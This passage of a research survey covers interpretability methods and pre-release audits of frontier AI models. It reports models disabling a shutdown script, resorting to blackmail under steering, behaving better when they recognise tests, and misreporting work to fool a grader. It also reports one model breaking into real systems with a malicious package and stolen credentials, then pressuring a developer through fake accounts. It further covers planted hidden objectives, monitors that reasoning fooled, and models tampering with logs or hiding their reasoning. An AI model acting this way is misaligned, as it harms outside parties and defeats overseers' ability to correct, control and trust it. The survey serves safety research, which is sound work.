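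Other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined probes in conditions that make a concept hard to detect. Autoencoder features occasionally performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers report that promising results disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong method to compare against. Many earlier successes had no such comparison, so they may not hold up either.

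Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the failure in the DeepMind experiment might count against an assumption about classifiers and be little evidence against autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts, he said, classifiers that use only a few of those concepts might not work better on unfamiliar prompts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against autoencoders if they miss it and ordinary probes don't. Nanda's argument is stronger for anyone choosing a monitoring tool, but Marks's is a good reason not to conclude that the features are wrong.

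The experiment also tested whether probes could detect harmful prompts, not whether they could predict the model's response. A harmful prompt had the same correct label whether or not the model went along with it, so even a perfect probe could have been useless for predicting the response. In the discussion of the results, one reader suggested testing whether features could predict a refusal when the model had read only part of the prompt, and pointed out that a model's own idea of harm may differ slightly from the dataset's. Learning what the model treats as harmful could then predict its behaviour better than checking how closely its idea matches the dataset's. Autoencoder features could therefore fail DeepMind's test and still be a good guide to the model's behaviour, but the test provides no evidence that they are.

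### A change of strategy

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and seven colleagues, announced a broader change. The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, which still seemed far out of reach, to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress.

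The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, and now thought it had made serious tactical errors. It had reduced the reconstruction error without knowing how small the error needed to be, or what people could do once it was that small. In future, the researchers would choose a task with a measurable result, try the simplest methods first, and develop complicated ones only if those failed. For work whose goal is understanding, the task could be to make and test a falsifiable prediction.

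In one of their examples, the researchers relied on a model's written reasoning rather than its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an agent on maths problems, learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. After reading its reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was merely confused about which instruction took priority. If so, telling it that the shutdown came before the maths should solve the problem. When they added this to the prompt, the model complied every time.

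The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, but for a known target it recommends collecting and studying examples. This makes prediction awkward, because an autoencoder may reveal an unexpected feature, but researchers then need other experiments to establish when that feature matters.

### Which features change the answer

Anthropic continued to work with features, and in May 2026 it published preliminary results on predicting their effects. *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded most strongly to text about the colour green and directly promoted words for green, so their labels would have been nearly the same. But when researchers suppressed one of them, the answer changed from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other had no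 effect.

The two features were connected to different later features. The effective one fed into features for naming colours in many languages, including one that promotes the word "green". The other fed into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web designers use for colours. If it helped the model produce these codes, suppressing it should affect the answer when someone asks for the hex code of green. When the researchers suppressed it, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. The feature's connections had led them to a kind of question it would affect, which its label alone had not.

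To test whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that did. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

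| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five features, guessing would rank the right one third on average. The usual descriptions would rank it at about 2.8, and all the information together would rank it at 2.4. The texts on which researchers base most labels were therefore barely better than guessing for identifying which feature would change an answer. The connections helped a little, but with only ten groups the size of the improvement is uncertain. The groups were also deliberately difficult, because the researchers had picked features that looked alike. Labels would presumably be better at distinguishing unrelated features, such as one for green and one for football.

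The researchers tried the same approach on several features related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation; the others were connected to talking about it. They tested the features in a scenario where an AI assistant finds out that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses to use the information. Amplifying the feature linked to acting on desperation made the model resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. The prediction was correct and concerned something more serious than colours, but it is a single case, and it shows how the model behaves when the feature is artificially strong. To predict whether the model would ever blackmail anyone without this intervention, we would need to know which situations activate the feature that strongly.

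### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons by mistake. He had helped find the early evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah traced a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published example. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), he also has a simpler explanation for the famous neuron for cats and cars, which he thinks responded to a V shape that both have in common.

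On this view, InceptionV1 was hard to read because design flaws made its later layers overflow. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with more modern components, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, where the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Under superposition, we would instead expect a small network to pack unrelated things together to save space.

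Cammarata reports something similar in language models, whose neurons can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones. He counts each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate "poles", which may have different functions. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, while about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

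These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines. Cammarata regards these as offshoots of a single job, but a stricter judge might count three. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" during training, and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final response makes sense given that history, but someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not have predicted it. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score and says that it depends on where one sets the thresholds.

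Work at Anthropic supports part of his case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's later calculations, whereas most earlier studies had looked at what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

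One example shows how much it matters whether a neuron is described by its output or by the prompts that activate it. A neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The prompts that activate it cover two unrelated subjects, and an automatic description of those prompts doesn't mention John, the output they have in common. Someone who knew about this shared output might guess that the neuron also helps the model to name the Beatle who wrote songs with Paul McCartney, but the automatic description gives no reason to guess this.

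### Testing descriptions of neurons

Cammarata's percentages are based on judgements about whether a neuron makes sense. In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether descriptions of neurons predict anything. The researchers used AI agents to experiment on the neurons of a newer Qwen model and write a short description of each, then gave the descriptions to another model.

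Given a description of a neuron, this judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The comparison with random text makes this an easy test. A judge told that a neuron responds to Colorado can pick out passages about Colorado even if the neuron responds equally to Utah. Strong activations are also rare. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 passages out of 100,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. It will find 95 of the 100, but it will also raise nearly 5,000 false alarms.

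In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues simulated neurons. They switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could undo. The agents also wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Both tests required predictions about new inputs, which a label that only fitted old examples could easily have got wrong.

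But these predictions are about single neurons, and someone has to combine them to predict what the model will say. Tigges and colleagues found that, in each layer they thinned out, they could keep only the strongest 7.8% of activations for each token while increasing the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. In this model, that still leaves 320 neurons per layer for each token. If descriptions recover about three-quarters of each neuron's contribution, the errors could cancel out or build up across layers, and only a test of many neurons together would show which happens.

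The number of neurons a person would have to read can grow with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that, even if each neuron were just as readable, a person would have about twenty times as many to read for each token.

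### Readable parts and unexplained behaviour

The critics mostly accept that many neurons are readable but deny that this brings researchers much closer to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, which doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Nanda found the work interesting but saw no reason to change his view of the field.

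Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. In a two-neuron loan network, anyone who had the weights could use the labels "money left over" and "excess debt" to work out every decision. With hundreds of active neurons in each of dozens of layers, all the labels could be correct without anyone being able to say what the neurons do together. Researchers at Transluce, which had helped to show that neurons make compact circuits, found that readable neurons weren't enough to explain complex behaviour. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

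A neuron with one clear function on ordinary text may have another on a jailbreak, and an audit that used only ordinary text would miss the second function. As testingthewaters points out, people wanted to understand language models partly because the models can do new things in situations outside their training. Goodfire's agents did write unusual texts, but they were looking for stronger activations of a known kind.

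Practical tests have given mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features did at DeepMind. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering. The neurons need no training, unlike probes and autoencoders, so they could be useful even where they are slightly less accurate.

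Shone and Dunlap also compared models' neurons before and after "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who had inspected the neurons would therefore expect the knowledge to be easier to bring back, through more training or an unusual prompt, than would someone who had seen only the model's answers and might think it was gone.

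## Inspecting frontier models before release

A model can be unsafe even when its answers look safe, as with the models that retained knowledge of cyberattacks after unlearning but didn't show it in their answers. Developers face this problem when they decide whether to release a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. They test the model in staged situations and use its behaviour there to predict what it will do in use. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic also inspected its models' activations to check these predictions. After several models broke into real computer systems, Anthropic used the same tools to investigate why.

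### Subtracting the awareness of a test

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misalignment (harmful or deceptive behaviour that the developer didn't intend) unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action.

The change was visible inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These features also responded to emails that Anthropic wrote to tempt the model into blackmail.

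To find out how much the good results depended on this recognition, Anthropic's researchers suppressed it by steering. Some of the directions they used were features like these. Another way to find a direction is to compare two prompts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. One prompt tells the model that it is being tested, and a matched prompt doesn't. Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's cancels most of what the prompts have in common and leaves a direction for "this is a test". The researchers then added or subtracted that direction at every layer, keeping its length to about a tenth of a typical activation vector's, a strength at which the model generally stayed coherent.

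When researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness direction from Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked on being in a test much less often and misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Some versions of the experiment produced no increase in misbehaviour.

Pushing a model's activations in any direction can disturb it, which might cause misbehaviour unrelated to evaluation awareness. The researchers therefore also steered with randomly chosen features as a control. If random directions of the same length had raised the rate to 3%, only the remaining 5 points could count as an effect of suppressing evaluation awareness.

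Anthropic's tests had found a misbehaviour rate of 0%, which suggested that Sonnet 4.5 would almost never misbehave in situations like the staged ones. The steering experiment showed that this forecast was too optimistic. But to get the figure of 8%, the researchers still had to stage the situations, run the altered model and count how often it misbehaved, rather than read the figure from the model's activations.

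The steered rate of 8% is a better guide than the unsteered rate to how the model behaves in situations that it takes to be real, provided the steering changed little else. It is not a forecast of how often the model misbehaves in use, because few users give the model the chance to blackmail anyone and customers get the model without the steering. Real emails can also look staged, in which case the ordinary model might behave well for the same reason that it did in the tests.

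Neel Nanda used the case to open *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his DeepMind team's change of strategy. Evaluation awareness has since become more common. In its system card documenting Claude Sonnet 5's testing, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though so far with only modest effects on its behaviour.

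### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can subtract a direction. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which doesn't require this. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses activations and rebuilds them, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of features.

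It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The "verbaliser" receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training adjusts both to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the original vector and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the size of its error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, trying out several descriptions and shifting towards those that led to the best reconstructions.

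The measure of success is

share explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation vector. If activations typically lie at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. In early experiments, some pairs of models began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models in each pair on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This kept the descriptions in English, but it also taught the verbaliser in advance what a plausible description sounds like.

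There is little sign that the two halves developed a private code, such as one that carries the real information in the order of the paragraphs. Shuffling the paragraphs, rewording them or translating them into French reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something the model used. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results to steer the model. The model then stopped using "rabbit". About half of the attempts worked as intended, while others ended in odd phrases such as "a mouse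 in a house of a cat".

Like Anthropic's earlier experiment with Dallas and Oakland, this tests a prediction about an output, but only in a model that the researchers had altered.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they analysed, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language the model was about to use and rarely to any other foreign language.

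The team guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer. A model trained on these would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The team searched the training data and found such examples. Inspection led to a correct prediction about the cause of behaviour that people had already noticed, rather than about new behaviour.

Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph confirmed this. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather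 than that it had planned to deceive anyone.

The team also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't express. For each conversation, it generated descriptions at 50 random points in the model's responses, and a grader flagged the conversation if any of the 50 mentioned a test. The grader flagged more than 5% of conversations in ten of the 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The method flagged two of 50 conversations from real programming work, both about designing tests.

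Nobody can check what the model actually recognised, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic never increased the measure and often reduced it. In one rewrite, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab.

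These checks are useful for comparing tests, but the percentages mean little on their own. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, checking 50 descriptions per conversation would flag about 5% of conversations. The percentages can also be too low. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions indicated, partly because 50 points cover little of a response thousands of tokens long.

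During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions revealed an attempt to mislead. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. It didn't explain why. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to fool it. From this, an auditor could reasonably expect similar tricks on other graded tasks, but couldn't predict how often they would occur or how serious they would be.

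### Descriptions that invent details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and further training didn't make these less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring points was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important claims by another method.

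They could measure these errors because they had the original text. They have no such record of what a model suspects or intends, and claims about these matter most to an auditor. The verbaliser is a language model, so it could infer more than the activation contains. Given an activation from a staged blackmail scenario, it might say the scenario looks like a test because it inferred this from the scenario's details, not because the activation encodes that suspicion. The steering experiments make this less likely as a general explanation, but they can't rule it out for any one description.

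The method is also too slow to apply to every token of a long conversation. It generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Auditors of a long task have to choose which tokens to inspect, so they may miss the point at which the model settled on a plan.

### Finding a motive that researchers had planted

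To compare their method with others, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that colleagues had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and one against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why it was doing so.

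An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Finding this root cause helps with prediction, because someone who had noticed only the chocolate would expect more odd recipes, while someone who knew about the study could ask whether the model would also show the remaining five preferences.

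| What the agent could search | Did natural language autoencoders help? | Did sparse autoencoders help? |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Yes, they made success possible | No |
| All the training data | Yes | No |
| Only the early training data, which included the invented study | No, a search was enough | No |

In the last case, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. It did worse with all the data, because it assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

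The benchmark is good evidence for using the method when auditors don't have the relevant data. However, the researchers read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model flaws. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. Auditors of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

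### Forecasting the effects of training

The researchers studying Opus 4.6 traced strange behaviour back to the training data. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, several of them from Anthropic, started from the training data and tried to forecast how it would change a model's character. They studied three traits: evil, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and a tendency to invent facts.

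They found a direction for each trait much as Anthropic did for evaluation awareness. They instructed the model to show the trait in one set of responses and not to show it in another. They then subtracted the average activations in the second set from those in the first to get a "persona vector". Adding this vector to the activations made the model show more of the trait.

For a set of training examples, the researchers then calculated

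projection difference = average of (a − a′) · v,

where v is the persona vector with a length of 1, a is the average activation over the response in the training data, and a′ is the same for the response that the model would have given by itself. Suppose the training responses average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction, and the model's own responses to the same questions average 1.2. The difference is 1.8, so training should push the model towards sycophancy. If its own responses also averaged 3.0, the same data would give no reason to expect a change.

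The researchers tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Some of the training sets displayed a trait openly, while others contained mistakes in subjects such as medicine or maths. The shift in a model's activations along a persona vector after training correlated strongly with how much the model showed that trait (0.76 to 0.97). This shift can only be measured after training, so it can't serve as a forecast. The researchers could calculate the projection difference before training, and it also predicted the result well.

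The correlations are less specific to each trait than they look. Vectors for the wrong trait had correlations of 0.34 to 0.86, presumably because training on bad answers tends to make several traits worse together. Many of the training sets were also deliberately bad, and distinguishing these from normal data is easier than ranking ordinary sets. A better test used examples from real conversations. Training on those with high projection differences strengthened the trait more than training on randomly chosen ones, even after a language model had filtered out examples that openly displayed it.

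This is the clearest case of internal representations helping people predict the effects of further training. The method only works for traits that someone has defined, and it needs the training responses in advance. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily for frontier models, and there the model produces its own responses during training, so there is no fixed set to measure beforehand.

The cause of a behaviour can be much harder to find in Anthropic's largest models. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic looked for the origin of one model's biased reasoning in its training data and in production models going back to the Claude 4 series, and reports finding no definitive root cause. It found that more alignment training reduced the bias, but it learned this by training and testing models.

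### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth. In each incident, a Claude model was asked to break into a fictional target. The model was told that there was no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment, and the model got into real systems belonging to other organisations.

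In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

Anthropic at first took this reasoning largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

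The investigators used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. An activation that closely resembled those that usually come before "real", for instance, would hint that the model was representing its target as real. For Mythos 5, the tools gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than it had. Anthropic gave more weight to the written reasoning and to the model's answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

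Experiments on the model's behaviour produced more definite results. Other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the model's tool outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task, and judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.

The investigators also replayed the task from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same rate as without the stronger evidence. It always abandoned its original route to uploading the package only when one line of text stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

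A prediction based on the model's stated beliefs would therefore have been wrong. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it took the internet for a simulation, good evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. The stated beliefs also misled new monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

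Anthropic writes that its auditing before release did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as in these incidents. Its earlier system cards had described milder versions, such as Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials, so an attentive reader could have expected some recklessness. But Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope, so it had no activations from that situation to inspect.

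### Did the newer models improve?

Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the result can't show what they would do on the real internet.

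Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the test.

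Researchers faced the same uncertainty with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. Subtracting the internal representations of evaluation awareness from the newer models could help to resolve it. If the models then behaved as badly as Mythos 5, and subtracting random directions had no such effect, better training would be a poor explanation for their original results.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a further report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. It describes examples the company had already observed, so it is not evidence of foresight either.

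### METR's review and Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. It bases this on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because Anthropic's alignment assessment found none. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

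METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

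METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The criticism matters for inspection because a method that finds some hidden problems can still miss others. The audit of Opus 4.6 uncovered unspoken evaluation awareness, but nobody knows what share of such cases it found, so an audit that finds no problems can't support much confidence.

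So far, investigators have had much other evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) points out that models in recent incidents left many traces in their written reasoning and in computer logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. Rein warns that a model working against its overseers might tamper with these records, and recommends that the systems storing them be protected as critical security infrastructure.

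The written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model plans an attack without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads only its written reasoning won't detect the plan.

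This was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities in December 2026, a year after Google DeepMind's team did. For years, it had mainly aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into readable components. The team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. Its practical work includes monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

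Both of these start from something a model is doing or has already done. But Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Persona vectors offer a way to do this for a few traits in small models. The biased reasoning in Mythos 5, however, came from a much larger training process whose effects Anthropic couldn't fully explain even afterwards.

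## Arguments about what inspection can and cannot foretell

Anthropic's inspections did not lead it to expect what Mythos 5 did, and researchers disagree about how much improved tools could help in such cases. Barez and colleagues regard the limits of mechanistic interpretability as open challenges and see no fundamental barrier. Others argue that some barriers would remain no matter how good the tools became.

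### Is there a general shortcut?

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "attack". Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its printing turned off and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when P finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

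In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. Even if someone has certified the current version as safe, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the next version will be. Having a second AI check the first doesn't solve this, because an AI able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, and would itself need to be verified. Further training also turns one version of a system into another, so a fully general method for forecasting the effects of training seems impossible too.

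*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, makes the more practical argument that an advanced AI acting in the world is plausibly computationally irreducible. Nobody can find the result of an irreducible process with much less work than running it. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000, by contrast, is reducible, since a formula gives 500,500 without the 999 additions. According to the essay, the most efficient way to predict an irreducible agent is generally to run it in the exact environment where it will act.

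Engineers, however, only need to know about the system they are working with. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can't get stuck the way P can. If we limit the length of its prompts and answers, we could in principle run every prompt and see what the model does. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite system can be checked this way, but warns that the check may take impossibly long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

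*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that developers should build models with guarantees from the start, since the impossibility applies only to checking an arbitrary AI. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a guarantee for one finite system does not carry over to whatever it turns itself into. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) questions the use of the theorem itself, arguing that it does not in general settle whether a machine has traits such as being moral or contained.

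A model's structure can also make checking easier. Barbiero and colleagues point out that if a compressed description of the input keeps everything that matters to the output, people can check the description's possible values instead of all the inputs. If a model reduces a small black-and-white image to ten yes-or-no concepts and bases its answer on those alone, people can check 1,024 combinations instead of about 10³⁰ images. Checking the combinations doesn't establish that the model detects the concepts correctly, and the method fails if the concept scores leak other information about the image.

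The irreducibility argument is weaker against rough predictions than against exact ones. Someone who can't predict a model's wording may still predict that it will refuse, and even the essay allows that coarse models have a realistic chance of predicting behaviour robustly out of distribution. Running the system to see what it does is also not always safe, for example when it would control a power station.

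### What a verifier can prove today

Researchers read sparse autoencoders and transcoders in place of a language model's own activations. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that these stand-ins may match the model on ordinary text but not when someone rewords it. Their proof is limited to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one example, replacing words with synonyms changed the strongest features from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

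For each layer, the researchers drew a region around the activations produced by reworded versions of a sentence. A verifier, which calculates with whole regions instead of single points, proved an upper limit on the difference between the stand-in and the model anywhere in that region. For the autoencoder at layer 1, the limit was typically below 1 for every activation, about as large as the changes that rewording can cause in the model itself. In later layers, the stand-ins were arguably too inaccurate to interpret.

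Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with this kind of check in mind reduced the limit by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest after rewording. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is unstable. Its next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when the researchers replaced a single word with a synonym.

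The proof shows that a bounded question about a particular network can have a definite answer. But it covers one layer at a time, because verifiers can't yet track a whole region of inputs through the full model. It also bounds only the error in a description of the activations, which doesn't guarantee what the model will output.

### Too short to be true

A description of a network could be easy to check and still be too long for anyone to use. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this criticism in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an account a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If an account that short could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

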